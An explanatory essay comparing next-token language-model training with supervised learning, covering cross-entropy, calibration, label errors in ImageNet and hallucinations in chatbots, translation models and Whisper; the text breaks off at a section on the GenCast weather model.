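# Do language models trained without ground truth differ in kind from supervised models?

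## How is each kind of model trained, and what does its score measure?

A machine-learning model is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. Training means searching for weights that give good outputs. For years the dominant method was supervised learning, in which people pair each input with an answer and a training program adjusts the weights until the model's outputs come close to the answers. Spam filters and image classifiers are trained this way. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, are first trained to predict the next word or piece of a word at each point in an enormous body of text, which nobody has marked as true or false.

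Language models also produce false statements in fluent prose. Some writers attribute this to the lack of a truth signal in training. They conclude that a language model differs in kind from a supervised model and that its falsehoods are not errors in the ordinary sense. Judging that claim requires knowing what each training procedure does, especially what goes into the loss, the number that training reduces.

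### A supervised classifier, step by step

LeCun, Bengio and Hinton (2015), in a review of deep learning for *Nature*, explain supervised learning with the example of a program that sorts photographs into houses, cars, people and pets. Developers first collect a large set of photographs and label each with its category. This pairs each input x (the pixels) with a recorded answer y (the category). Machine-learning researchers call the recorded answers the ground truth, but the term means only that the model is scored against them. Labellers make mistakes, so a recorded answer may be wrong.

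Take a photograph of a dog with the label "pet". The model turns the pixels into four scores, and a formula called softmax converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one. Early in training these might be 0.30 for house, 0.25 for car, 0.25 for person and 0.20 for pet. Next comes the loss. For classification the common choice is cross-entropy, which van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, a graduate textbook, write as

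−Σ y_c ln ŷ_c

where the sum runs over the categories c, ŷ_c is the model's probability for category c, and y_c is 1 for the recorded category and 0 for the others. All the terms but one vanish. What remains is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the recorded answer: here −ln 0.20, or about 1.61. Had the model given "pet" a probability of 0.90, the loss would have been 0.105.

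An algorithm called backpropagation then calculates how much the loss would rise or fall if each weight grew by a tiny amount, and the program moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. The program averages these effects over a small batch of photographs before each step, and repeats the process with new batches until the average loss stops falling.

A model could reach a low loss on the training photographs by memorising them, so developers keep some labelled photographs out of training and test the finished model on those. A model that does well on the training set and badly on the held-out set has overfitted, usually by fitting the noise in its examples along with the pattern. The held-out labels come from the same source as the training labels, so the test measures how well the model matches recorded answers on new inputs.

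Labelling data by hand is expensive. In *Supervision and truth*, an essay in the newsletter *Apperceptive*, Sam (2024) writes that hand-labelling a data set of suitable size costs hundreds of thousands or even millions of dollars. Van Duijn and colleagues note that the breakthrough in image classification came only after researchers had built ImageNet, a collection of millions of hand-labelled images.

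### Next-token prediction

The text used to train a language model already contains the answers. A program called a tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary of tens or hundreds of thousands of entries. Each token can then serve as the recorded answer, or label, for the tokens before it. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) gives an example with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. For the input "The quick brown fox", the label is "jumps", and training raises the probability of that token among the 32,000. For the input "The quick brown fox jumps", the label is "over".

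*The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (Aboulalaâ, 2026) describes how developers join articles into one long stream and cut it into blocks of, say, 4,096 tokens. Each block yields thousands of input-and-answer pairs. *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) reproduces the relevant lines from nanoGPT, a small open implementation, in which the list of targets is the list of input tokens shifted by one place.

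For each position the model produces a score for every token in the vocabulary, softmax turns the scores into probabilities, and the program computes the loss. For a text of T tokens the cross-entropy loss is

L(θ) = −(1/T) Σ ln P_θ(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1})

with the sum running from t = 1 to T. Here θ stands for the weights, and P_θ(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1}) is the probability that the model gave to the token actually standing at position t, given all the tokens before it. In words, the loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what came next. Backpropagation and the update then proceed as in the photograph sorter.

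This is the same loss as the classifier's, with the vocabulary in place of the four categories. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) notes that the task resembles image classification, with one major difference: the predictions within a text depend on one another, whereas the usual theory treats training photographs as independent draws.

Researchers classify the same procedure differently. *Diversity or Precision?* (2025) treats it as supervised learning in which the data set fixes the "ground-truth token". In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues call it unsupervised learning, specifically density estimation, which means estimating a probability distribution from samples. Van Duijn and colleagues call it self-supervised learning, meaning that the answer comes from the data and nobody labels it. They write that there are no explicit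 labels and, a few lines later, that each token serves as a label. Both statements are correct, because the procedure has the input, recorded answer, loss and update of supervised learning, but the recorded answer is whatever the writer of the text put next.

During pretraining, the model predicts each token from the actual text before it, even if it gave some of those earlier tokens a low probability. This practice is called teacher forcing. When someone later uses the model to write, each new token also builds on the tokens the model has already generated. The pretraining loss therefore scores predictions about existing text, not text the model generated.

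Researchers also test language models on held-out data, as they do supervised models, by setting some text aside and computing the same loss on it. A table of every passage in the corpus with its frequency would fit the training text perfectly but fail this test because, as Aboulalaâ explains, it gives any new passage a probability of zero. A neural network avoids this by compressing each context into a list of numbers, so that contexts with similar continuations get similar lists. Adjusting the network for one wording during training then also affects its predictions for wordings that the corpus never contained.

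### Where the loss is lowest

Suppose that a corpus contains the words "The capital of Australia is" many times, and that the next token is "Canberra" in 70% of the cases and "Sydney" in the other 30%. A model that gives probability q to Canberra and 1 − q to Sydney has an average loss at this point of

L(q) = −0.7 ln q − 0.3 ln(1 − q)

With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. The loss for several values of q:

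| Probability for Canberra / Sydney | Loss where the text has "Canberra" | Loss where the text has "Sydney" | Average loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 / 0.01 | 0.010 | 4.605 | 1.389 |
| 0.90 / 0.10 | 0.105 | 2.303 | 0.765 |
| 0.70 / 0.30 | 0.357 | 1.204 | 0.611 |
| 0.50 / 0.50 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 0.30 / 0.70 | 1.204 | 0.357 | 0.950 |

The model in the top row assigns almost all its probability to the true answer, and its loss is more than twice that of the model that matches the corpus. Nearly all of the 1.389 comes from the passages with "Sydney", each of which has a loss of 4.605 nats. Even the model in the bottom row, which assigns the wrong city a higher probability than the right one, has a lower loss than the model in the top row. A model that assigned Canberra a probability of 1 would have an infinite loss, because it would assign "Sydney" a probability of zero, and the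 logarithm of zero is minus infinity.

Training arrives at 70/30 because of how each update changes the model's score for "Canberra". If q is the probability the model gives "Canberra", the update raises that score in proportion to 1 − q when the text has "Canberra" and lowers it in proportion to q when the text has "Sydney". The average change over the corpus is proportional to 0.7(1 − q) − 0.3q, or 0.7 − q, which is zero when q is 0.70. At q = 0.99 it is −0.29, so further training on this corpus would lower q even though Canberra is the correct answer.

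Nothing here depends on there being only two answers. For any corpus distribution p and model distribution q, the cross-entropy splits into two parts:

cross-entropy = H(p) + D(p‖q)

The first part, the entropy of the text, is a floor that depends only on the corpus. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's probabilities are from the frequencies in the text, and is zero only when they match. In the example, the floor is 0.611, and the divergence is 0 for the matching model and 0.778 for the 0.99/0.01 model. The same split holds for every context in the corpus, with each context weighted by how often it occurs.

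Statisticians studied this property long before language models, to encourage honest forecasts. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) defines a scoring rule as proper if a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the probabilities from which the outcome is drawn, and strictly proper if no other report does equally well. *Language Generation with Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (2024) applies the idea to text: a strictly proper loss is lowest only when the model's distribution equals that of the data. Aboulalaâ adds the reason for choosing the logarithm. Up to rescaling, it is the only strictly proper rule that depends solely on the probability of the event that occurred, which allows a program to compute the loss token by token.

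The same arithmetic applies to the photograph sorter. If labellers mark 70% of the pictures in a group that the model cannot tell apart as "person" and 30% as "pet", its cross-entropy on that group is lowest when it assigns those labels probabilities of 0.70 and 0.30.

Aboulalaâ writes that a language model has "no term in its objective [that] refers to the world", and that a high probability means a passage is typical, not necessarily correct. This accurately describes the formula, which contains the tokens of the corpus and the model's probabilities for them. A fact about Australia can therefore affect the loss only through what people wrote about Australia.

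Real training only approaches this minimum. The corpus is a finite sample, the network usually cannot represent the true distribution of the language exactly, and Kalai and colleagues remark that matching the distribution would take a prohibitive amount of data. The loss also determines only the probabilities, not how a program picks a word from them. If the program draws at random according to the probabilities, the 0.70/0.30 model produces "Sydney" about three times in ten. If it always takes the most probable token, both that model and the 0.99/0.01 model produce "Canberra" every time.

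### From base model to chatbot

Next-token training on a large general corpus is called pretraining, and it produces a base model. A base model approximates the distribution of its training text, and its natural use is to continue a passage. Van Duijn and colleagues describe base models as generally not yet suited to specific practical applications.

Post-training is the further training that turns a base model into something like an assistant. It often begins with training on demonstrations, which are examples of instructions paired with good responses. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training* stresses that this step uses the same next-token loss as pretraining, but on different data. Developers then commonly train on human preferences. In one standard method, people compare responses, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict which ones they prefer, and developers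 train the language model to produce responses that the reward model rates highly. Developers can also have the model write answers to problems and reward it according to each answer's score. Unlike pretraining, both methods evaluate text that the model itself produced.

A hallucination is a plausible false statement that a language model produces. In May 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, then a leading open model, for the birthday of Adam Kalai, their paper's first author, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. Some researchers instead define a hallucination as output without a basis in the training data or the prompt. The two definitions usually agree, but they differ on the Australian example. "Sydney" is a plausible falsehood that appears in the corpus, so it is a hallucination under the first definition, which Kalai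 and colleagues use, but not under the second.

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. The idea comes from weather forecasting, and *Classifier Calibration* (Silva Filho, Song and colleagues, 2021) illustrates it with a table of 123 rain forecasts from 1920. Rain fell on 8 of the 15 occasions when the forecast chance was 40 to 49%. That is 53%, so the forecasts in that range were slightly too low. A spam filter is calibrated if, for example, 70% of the messages it gives a 70% chance of being spam are spam. Checking this requires many predictions. Calibration also differs from accuracy. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who announces a 30% chance every morning is perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts don't distinguish rainy days from dry ones.

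Researchers can check a language model's probabilities against the corpus or against the facts. The 0.70/0.30 model is calibrated with respect to the corpus, since 70% of the passages continue with "Canberra". It would be calibrated with respect to the facts if, of all the answers to which it gives a probability of 70%, 70% were true. Testing this requires a large set of questions with checked answers.

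## Why do some say that language models differ in kind?

In the Australian example, a model that starts out 99% sure that the capital is Canberra, the right answer, lowers its loss by becoming less sure. Some writers argue from facts like this one that nothing in a language model's training signals truth, so language models differ in kind from supervised models. *Supervision and truth*, published by the newsletter writer Sam on 31 May 2024, is the fullest statement of this difference-in-kind thesis.

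### The argument in *Supervision and truth*

Sam begins with hand-made labels, which are expensive and often wrong. If 30% of the motorcycles in a training set are labeled "bicycle", the model will be bad at telling the two apart, and researchers have struggled to find algorithms that catch such mistakes. Some things, such as an e-bike or a Vespa, have no obvious label.

Next-token prediction doesn't need human labellers. Sam describes it as "turning unlabeled data into labeled data", and adds that all unsupervised learning works in some similar way. People contribute their knowledge by designing the prediction problem rather than by inspecting each example.

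Sam grants that language models learn from labels, so the thesis has to rest on what the labels record. The token after "The capital of Australia is" records what a writer put there. Suppose developers instead asked for the next token that would make the whole statement true. They could no longer produce the label by shifting the text one place. Somebody would have to check each statement, which would bring back all the expense of hand-labelling, for a data set roughly the size of the internet. Sam expects these labels to be harder to collect than labels for motorcycles, because deciding whether a remark is serious, let alone true, takes far more interpretation.

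Laid out as premises and conclusions, the thesis is:

1. Supervised training compares a model's outputs with right answers.
2. Next-token training compares them with existing text, which may be true, false or neither.
3. No automatic method can extract truth labels from that text.
4. Therefore next-token training never measures how close an output is to the truth.
5. Therefore a false statement is not a training error. In the Australian example, the model with the lowest loss is one that gives "Sydney" a probability of 0.30.
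6. Therefore more training of the same sort cannot remove false statements.

Sam doesn't number the steps, and expresses the last one as a doubt that language models will ever suit uses such as summarising search results. Other writers emphasise the fifth step more. One is the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who said that hallucination is, in some sense, all that language models do (quoted in Willison 2023).

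The sixth step does not follow from the fourth alone. Pretraining text has no labels for spelling either, yet large pretrained models rarely misspell words or leave brackets unclosed, as Kalai and colleagues point out in OpenAI's September 2025 announcement of their paper. Spelling and brackets follow consistent patterns, so those errors disappear with scale. Reducing a loss can therefore improve something that the loss doesn't measure, as long as the two are correlated in the data.

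Truth may be unlike spelling, because the usual spelling of a word is nearly always correct, while a false belief can be more common in print than the fact. But this has to be argued separately. Sam claims that the labels needed for judging truth "do not exist, even implicitly" in the training text. The sixth step depends on this claim, which is much stronger than the observation that nobody has labelled the text.

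### Glue on pizza

Sam's example is Google's AI Overviews, in which a language model summarises search results. Google announced in May 2024 that it was bringing them to everyone in the United States. One overview answered a search about cheese not sticking to pizza by recommending glue. Digital Trends traced the advice to an 11-year-old Reddit comment that was clearly a joke. Sam argues that a person who found that comment would recognise the joke from experience and from knowing how other people think. But the sentences of a deadpan joke look like any other sentences, so they contain nothing for a training algorithm to "latch onto".

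Google's explanation in *AI Overviews*, a post from the same month, complicates the example. According to the post, AI Overviews are "not simply generating an output based on training data". Google's ranking systems find relevant pages, and the company designed the feature to show only information that top results support. The glue advice came from sarcastic or "troll-y" forum posts among those results. The post also discusses the query "How many rocks should I eat?", which practically nobody had searched for before screenshots of the answer spread. Few web pages treat the question seriously, but a geological software company had republished a satirical piece about it, and the overview used and linked to that page.

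By this account, the model received the joke along with the user's question. If so, the glue answer is poor evidence about the falsehoods a model absorbs in pretraining, which are the subject of the thesis. It is evidence of a narrower problem, that a trained model can fail to discount a joke in its source material, but the feature's design may be partly responsible even for that, since the feature was meant to repeat what top results supported. Google adds that its other search features also misread queries and run short of good pages. A feature that only copied a passage from the top result could have displayed the same joke.

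Google had an obvious interest in blaming the sources rather than the model, but its repairs fit Sam's diagnosis fairly well. It improved its detection of nonsensical queries, reduced the use of satire and limited user-generated content in answers that could mislead. These measures mostly control which questions and pages reach the model, and do little to improve its judgement of them. They also took time to work, as Fortune (2024) reported in mid-June that the glue answer still sometimes appeared.

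### Versions from learning theory, philosophy and law

Li, Raman and Tewari (2024) make a related mathematical argument in *Generation through the lens of learning theory*. They write that a true label guides the model in classification, whereas generation "lacks a clear notion of correctness", which makes it hard to define a loss. Next-token prediction does have a loss, the cross-entropy, but their remark makes sense for whole outputs, because a request for a poem or a new drug molecule has no single right answer to compare the result with.

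They then study generation as a game. An adversary secretly picks a set of valid strings and reveals its members one by one. After each, the generator must produce a new string, and it incurs a loss if that string falls outside the set or repeats one already shown. Correctness is well defined in the game, but the generator gets no feedback on it, because it does not know the set and never observes the loss. Li and colleagues prove that some classes of sets permit generation but not prediction and others the reverse, so the two tasks do differ mathematically. This does not settle whether language models differ from classifiers in their relation to truth, because "valid" in the game can stand for any property, and because every string the adversary reveals is valid, which is not true of text on the web.

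Supporters of the thesis might cite OpenAI's announcement, in which Kalai and colleagues write that pretraining differs from traditional machine learning because no label marks a statement as true or false. The model learns from samples of fluent text, with no counterexamples. But they don't infer a difference in kind. They say that some errors would be inevitable even with labels, and that hallucinations are not inevitable, because a model can decline to answer. They propose changing how tests are scored so that a confident error loses more points than an admission of uncertainty.

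In *"Why language models hallucinate" — according to OpenAI*, Abbott accepts the remark about labels but rejects the remedy, penalties for confident errors. Abbott argues that developers train language models to produce fluent language, so there is no reason to expect the models to tell valid statements from invalid ones, and that such penalties conflict with the purpose of the training. Abbott compares a language model to a 3D printer, which can make a very detailed object but cannot tell whether the object suits its purpose.

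The comparison assumes that the two abilities are unrelated. That is plausible for a printer, which follows a design someone else supplied. But a language model has to predict what comes next in a text, which often depends on the facts. A model with no information about the Moon landings will be worse at predicting articles about them.

*Talking About Large Language Models* (Shanahan, 2022) also uses the Moon landings as its leading example. Given the words "The first person to walk on the Moon was", a model may well respond with "Neil Armstrong". Shanahan writes that, in an important sense, the user is asking which words are likely to come next, given the statistics of a vast body of text, and not who walked on the Moon. The model performs the same operation when it is prompted with "Twinkle twinkle" or asked where Frodo Baggins went after the destruction of the ring, although a reader sees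 the three answers as a fact about the world, a line of a nursery rhyme and an event in a novel. Shanahan calls it "a profound category mistake" to confuse knowing that "Burundi" is a likely word with knowing that Burundi lies south of Rwanda.

He restricts this to the bare-bones model, his term for the architecture and its trained weights. He writes that people don't make the same mistake when they suggest that a whole system built around the model might have beliefs, although a simple question-answering program does not. Some readers still took the paper as reductionist. He corrects them in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024), saying that he generally prefers to ask how people use words, or should use them.

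He contrasts language models with people, who can look at the world, consult a reference book or argue with a friend. Marcus, in *Humans versus Machines*, likewise contrasts the errors of language models with those of humans. But a program that sorts photographs cannot look anything up or argue with anyone either. These arguments may show how machines differ from people, but they do not show that language models differ in kind from other machine-learning models.

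In *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?*, the Oxford researchers Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024) make an argument closer to Sam's. They call language models "incidental truth tellers". The models are often right because reliable information appears often in their training data, but nobody has consistently fact-checked those data, which also contain jokes, opinions and fiction. The researchers reject the view that hallucinations are a temporary defect that more and better data will cure. They write that more data can make a model sound more convincing without making it more reliable.

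They are less pessimistic about other kinds of training. Fine-tuning on authoritative sources can provide an outside check, and they list careful curation and long-term expert feedback among the ways to improve reliability. They doubt that such methods are robust, because human raters reward persuasive wording and easily checked facts. They also think a complete fix would require an exhaustive, widely accepted body of knowledge to measure against. Still, this leaves room for much improvement after pretraining, so their argument supports the sixth step of the thesis only if "the same sort" of training means next-token prediction on unchecked text.

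### Three tests for a difference in kind

Most of these writers agree about how training works. They disagree about what follows, and the word "kind" hides much of the disagreement. A model that sorts birds and a model that sorts cars differ in their data and their labels, and nobody would put them in separate categories for that. For the thesis to be more than a description of two training sets, it should pass three tests:

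1. Absence: one side wholly lacks a property that the other side has.
2. Persistence: greater scale and more data do not remove the lack.
3. Different errors: the lack produces errors of a different sort from those on the other side.

Absence concerns the premises about right answers and truth labels. It holds only if supervised models have a truth signal and language models have none, not even an indirect one. The first condition requires the recorded answers to be more than somebody's labels, and Sam's mislabelled motorcycles already cast some doubt on that.

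There is some reason to doubt the latter. In *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) could predict from a model's internal state whether its answer would be truthful before it generated the answer, although nobody had trained it with truth labels. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) offers a possible mechanism. It describes an artificial world in which each short text makes two claims, and texts with a true first claim tend to have a true second one. In that world, a model can lower its ordinary prediction loss by inferring early whether a text is truthful. The researchers built the correlation between the two claims into their data, so the result shows that text can carry an implicit truth signal, but not how strong that signal is on the web.

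The claim that more of the same training cannot remove falsehoods depends on whether they persist as models are scaled up. Early evidence supported the claim. *TruthfulQA* (2021) tested the models of its day on 817 questions and found that the larger ones were less truthful. The best, a version of GPT-3, was truthful on 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for humans. Those models are now several generations old, and a fall in truthfulness over one range of sizes is weak evidence about larger models or better data.

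Two papers from 2026 examine the point more directly. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* reports that when false material in a controlled corpus is internally consistent, the training objective does not filter it out. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* tests whether models follow what is true or what sounds true. It shows a model examples that are plainly true or false, such as the claim that the Renaissance began in Japan, and then tests it on popular misconceptions and on surprising truths, such as the fact that a day on Mercury lasts longer than its year. During pretraining, models switch back and forth between following truth and following plausibility, so further pretraining does not seem to reliably fix the problem. But a model that follows truth over plausibility even some of the time is hard to reconcile with the view that text contains no trace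 of the difference.

The requirement that the errors differ concerns the fifth step, that a falsehood is not a training error. Suppose, to use an example from Kalai and colleagues, that developers correctly label millions of pet photographs with each animal's birthday. The training is fully supervised, but the model will still get birthdays wrong because nothing in a photograph reveals the date. If a language model gets a person's birthday wrong because nothing in its training text lets it predict the date, its error looks much like the photograph model's, although only the photograph model was trained on true answers.

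The comparison also has to use the same meaning of "error" for both models. A language model that matches its corpus and generates "Sydney" has made no error as measured by its loss, although the statement is false. A classifier that matches the labels on Sam's motorcycles, including the wrong ones, also makes no error by that measure.

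## Do supervised models learn from the truth?

The loss in supervised training compares a model's outputs with recorded answers, which may be wrong, but the difference-in-kind thesis starts from the premise that they are compared with right answers. Accuracy also depends on recorded answers, since it is the share of held-out examples on which the model's top answer matches the label. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) calls this "original accuracy" and contrasts it with "corrected accuracy", which researchers can compute only after people have found and fixed the wrong labels. In practice, developers usually see only the original figure.

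### How often are the labels wrong?

Northcutt and colleagues examined the test sets of ten widely used collections of images, text and audio. Checking every label by hand would have cost too much, so they used trained models to pick out suspicious labels. They then showed each suspicious example, or a sample of them for the two largest collections, to five paid online workers. A label counted as wrong if fewer than three of the five supported it, and about half of the suspicious labels were wrong by this standard. The estimated error rates averaged at least 3.3%. They ranged from 0.15% for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, to 10% for QuickDraw, a set of doodles, with ImageNet at 5.8%.

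The workers saw only labels that had looked suspicious, and most ImageNet labels had not. Experts then reviewed a sample of both suspicious and unsuspicious labels, spending 67 seconds on each, compared with the workers' five. They found problems with 16% of the unsuspicious labels, which raised the estimate for ImageNet to about 20%. But more than half of those problems were pictures that fitted two labels equally well, so 20% overstates how often the recorded label is clearly wrong.

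A more thorough audit gives a figure in between. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) trained seven people to relabel ImageNet's 50,000 validation images from scratch. About 12% of the original labels were wrong. A third of the images had more than one valid label, and 3.8% showed nothing from any of ImageNet's 1,000 categories. One reason for the errors is that the original labels typically came from the search queries that had turned up the images, not from the images themselves. Some of the mistakes are hard to spot. A snake labelled "Saharan horned viper" was actually a sidewinder, which looks almost identical to a non-expert. The team confirmed this by tracing the photograph to a wildlife biologist in Utah.

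Careful people also disagree about which labels are wrong. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) compared this audit with an earlier one, ReaL, in which raters accepted or rejected categories that models had proposed. Guo counted 11.1% of the labels as wrong under the newer audit and 15.7% under ReaL, and the two audits agree on whether a label is right for only 86% of the images. Northcutt's experts at first agreed with one another on 77% of the images they reviewed.

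Some of this disagreement is about the categories rather than the pictures. ImageNet has cases like Sam's e-bike and Vespa. Volkov and colleagues had to decide whether a toy gun is a gun and whether a face in a mirror is a face, so they added tags for imitations and reflections. They had also begun by asking for every visible object, but gave this up because the answer depended on how hard each person looked. The right answer for pictures like these depends partly on a convention someone had to choose. The problem nearly disappears when the categories are few and ordinary. CIFAR-10, a set of small images, has ten categories, such as "ship" and "horse". Guo reports that when about 50 people voted on each test image, the most common vote differed from the label in 0.8% of cases.

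### What wrong labels do to a classifier

In Sam's example of a bad data set, 30% of the motorcycles are labelled "bicycle". Suppose the mislabelled motorcycles were chosen at random and all the bicycles are labelled correctly. A picture then contains no information about whether its motorcycle was mislabelled. So for clear pictures of motorcycles, the loss behaves as it did for Canberra and Sydney, and is lowest when the model gives "motorcycle" a probability of 0.70. If a classifier starts with a probability of 0.99, further training on these labels lowers it towards 0.70, even though "motorcycle" is correct.

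The model's top answer for a clear picture of a motorcycle is still "motorcycle", but it makes more mistakes on blurred pictures. If 65% of a group of similar-looking blurred pictures show motorcycles, and only 70% of those are labeled correctly, then only 45.5% of the group (0.65 × 0.70) is labeled "motorcycle", and a model that fits the labels answers "bicycle". The same thing happens whenever the true share of motorcycles is between 50% and about 71%.

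Real labelling mistakes are mostly not random. A tiger is more likely to be mislabelled "cheetah" than "CD player", as Northcutt and colleagues put it, and their human checks confirmed that the errors in these test sets are mainly systematic. Suppose instead that the mislabelled 30% are exactly the lightweight off-road motorcycles. The model can recognise those, and it learns to call them bicycles with a probability close to 1. More data from the same labellers will only push that probability higher. The held-out labels contain the same mistake, so the model scores 100% on motorcycles although it is wrong about 30% of them. Under random mislabelling, a model that identified every motorcycle correctly would score only about 70%, so measured accuracy ranks the worse model higher.

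Something similar happens in real classifiers. Northcutt and colleagues ranked 34 models on the ImageNet pictures for which workers had agreed on a better label. NASNet-large came first on the original, wrong labels and 29th on the corrected ones. ResNet-18, a small model, went from last to first. The researchers suggest that bigger models reproduce the labellers' systematic mistakes more closely. But another ResNet model had both picked out the suspicious pictures and proposed the new labels, which probably favoured its relatives, so the result should be discounted somewhat.

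Volkov and colleagues found a similar pattern using new labels made by people. On these labels, the accuracy of supervised models rose by up to 1.2%, while the accuracy of multimodal language models, which accept images as well as text, rose by 5–6%. We would expect this difference if the supervised models had learned ImageNet's mistakes along with its categories. Here too, the results may be biased, since the annotators could consult multimodal models' suggestions when they checked their work.

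Supervised models do not always reproduce wrong labels, however. Guo looked at 66 classifiers trained on ImageNet's labels and found 1,892 validation images for which all of them gave an answer different from the recorded label. Where the audit reached a verdict, the label was wrong for 61% of these images. For 71%, at least one classifier named something that was in the picture. The classifiers had learned enough from other pictures to correctly identify some images whose ground-truth labels were wrong.

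### Right answers and invented content

The thesis also implies that training on right answers should protect a model from the kind of falsehood that language models produce. Machine translation is a good test of this, because developers train translation models on sentences paired with reference translations. *Probing Causes of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translations* (2022) gives the loss as the cross-entropy over the tokens of the reference translation. This differs from a language model's loss only in that the predictions also depend on the source sentence.

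"Hallucination" has a slightly different meaning in tasks like translation. *The Pitfalls of Defining Hallucination* (van Deemter, 2024) points out that the test in such tasks is whether the output matches the input, not whether it is true. A hallucination in translation is content that the source sentence does not contain, so a faithful translation of a false sentence is not a hallucination, even though it is false.

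Guerreiro, Voita and Martins (2022), in *Looking for a Needle in a Haystack*, trained a German–English model on several million sentence pairs and tested it on clean sentences of the same type. The model translated a German sentence complaining about the price of bus and underground tickets in Stockholm as "The hotel is located in the centre of Stockholm, close to the train station." It translated another, which invited guests to open their windows and enjoy the view, as "The staff were very friendly and helpful." Such cases are rare. Earlier work put the rate at 0.2–2%, and the researchers expected theirs to be near the bottom of that range. To find examples, they used automatic methods to select 3,415 mostly suspicious translations from about 1.3 million. Professional translators judged 294 of the 3,415 to be hallucinations and 60% of the 3,415 to be correct.

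The hallucination rate rises steeply where training examples are scarce. *Hallucinations in Large Multilingual Translation Models* (Guerreiro, Alves and colleagues, 2023) tested the M2M models, which learned to translate among 100 languages from 7.5 billion sentence pairs. The table gives average rates for translation into and out of English.

| Model size (parameters) | Languages with little training data | Languages with a medium amount | Languages with plenty |
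|---|---|---|---|
| 418 million | 15.2% | 0.25% | 0.025% |
| 1.2 billion | 12.5% | 0.11% | 0.010% |
| 12 billion | 11.2% | 0.03% | 0% |

A few very bad language pairs push up the averages in the first column, where the medians are between 1% and 3%. Even so, a supervised model thirty times larger than the smallest one often invented content when it had seen few reference translations. Some of the invented content came from the reference translations themselves. More than one in eight hallucinations in Tamil contained toxic text, and the researchers found reference translations that matched the toxic hallucinations exactly in the web data behind the training set.

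The same study offers some evidence that language models err differently. When the researchers introduced small mistakes such as misspellings into the source sentences, ChatGPT's failures tended to be translations into the wrong language, surplus text or refusals to translate. The M2M models often got stuck repeating characters, which ChatGPT never did. But ChatGPT also differed from them in size and in its training on human feedback, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of having right answers. The difference in errors is also smaller for low-resource languages. *Is MT Ready for the Next Crisis or Pandemic?* (2026) reports that language models used as translators still invent whole passages in Dinka and Kanuri, including some that match the topic but are otherwise unrelated to the source sentence.

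Speech recognition is a second case. Whisper, which OpenAI released in 2022, learned to transcribe from 680,000 hours of speech data, according to *Calm-Whisper* (2025). In *Careless Whisper*, Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024) tested it on 13,140 short clips of interviews with people with and without aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. They ran the clips twice, a few days or weeks apart, and checked by hand the transcripts that had changed and were longer than what the speaker had said. Whisper had invented text in 1.4% of the clips. The true rate was probably higher, because the method missed invented text that was the same both times. One speaker said only "pick the bread and peanut butter", and the transcript added "In a large mixing bowl, combine the softened butter." Of the transcripts with invented text, 38% contained something harmful, such as violence or a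 made-up illness. OpenAI then updated Whisper, and by December 2023 only 12 of the 187 affected clips still produced invented text.

Invented text is far more common when nobody is speaking and the correct transcript is empty. *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (Barański et al., 2025) played such clips to Whisper and collected the phrases it produced most often. According to *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026), a later version, large-v3, produced text for 40.3% of these clips. *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (Aparin, Popov et al., 2026) measured 86.88% for the same version on a different set of clips, so the rate depends heavily on the sounds chosen.

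Many of the phrases resemble subtitles, which suggests where some of the trouble comes from. *Does Whisper understand Swiss German?* (2024) describes a transcript of a conversation that ended with "Subtitles by" and a name. Subtitlers do put such credits over silence or music. If Whisper's training data included them, the model was reproducing recorded answers that did not match the audio. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026) notes that developers trained two newer recognisers, Distil-Whisper and Kotoba-Whisper, on transcripts that Whisper, rather than a person, had generated.

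Koenecke and colleagues ran the 187 affected clips through services from five other companies and found no comparable inventions. They also suspected that Whisper relied more on the techniques behind language models, which might support the thesis. But the test was biased against Whisper, because it used only clips on which Whisper had already failed. More recent recognisers also invent text. *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026) reports that three of them wrote text for 25–29% of recordings that contained only noise. The paper's own model did so for 4.5%, on a test set that its developers had put together.

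The suspicion is partly right, because Whisper does write token by token, with each token depending on the ones before. But the part of Whisper that writes was also trained on transcripts, so its inventions cannot be due to a lack of right answers in the training signal. They seem to come more from generating free text when the input barely constrains it. An image classifier cannot invent a sentence, because it can only choose from its list of categories. But if the photograph sorter receives a picture of a teapot, softmax still makes it divide a total probability of one among house, car, person and pet.

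Better training examples do help. *CrisperWhisper* (2024), a variant designed to transcribe word for word, invented nothing harmful on the recordings that Koenecke's team identified, although it got stuck repeating itself on ten of them. Calm-Whisper cut invented text on non-speech audio by more than 80% without making speech recognition worse.

### Weather forecasts without labellers

GenCast, a weather model from Google DeepMind, has no labelled data at all. Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2023), in *GenCast*, trained it on records of the global atmosphere from 1979 to 2018. The input is the state of the weather at two moments 12 hours apart, and the target is the state 12 hours later: temperature, wind, humidity and other quantities at every point on a grid. To make a 15-day forecast, the program feeds each predicted state back in and repeats the step 30 times. In symbols, with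 X_t for the weather at step t,
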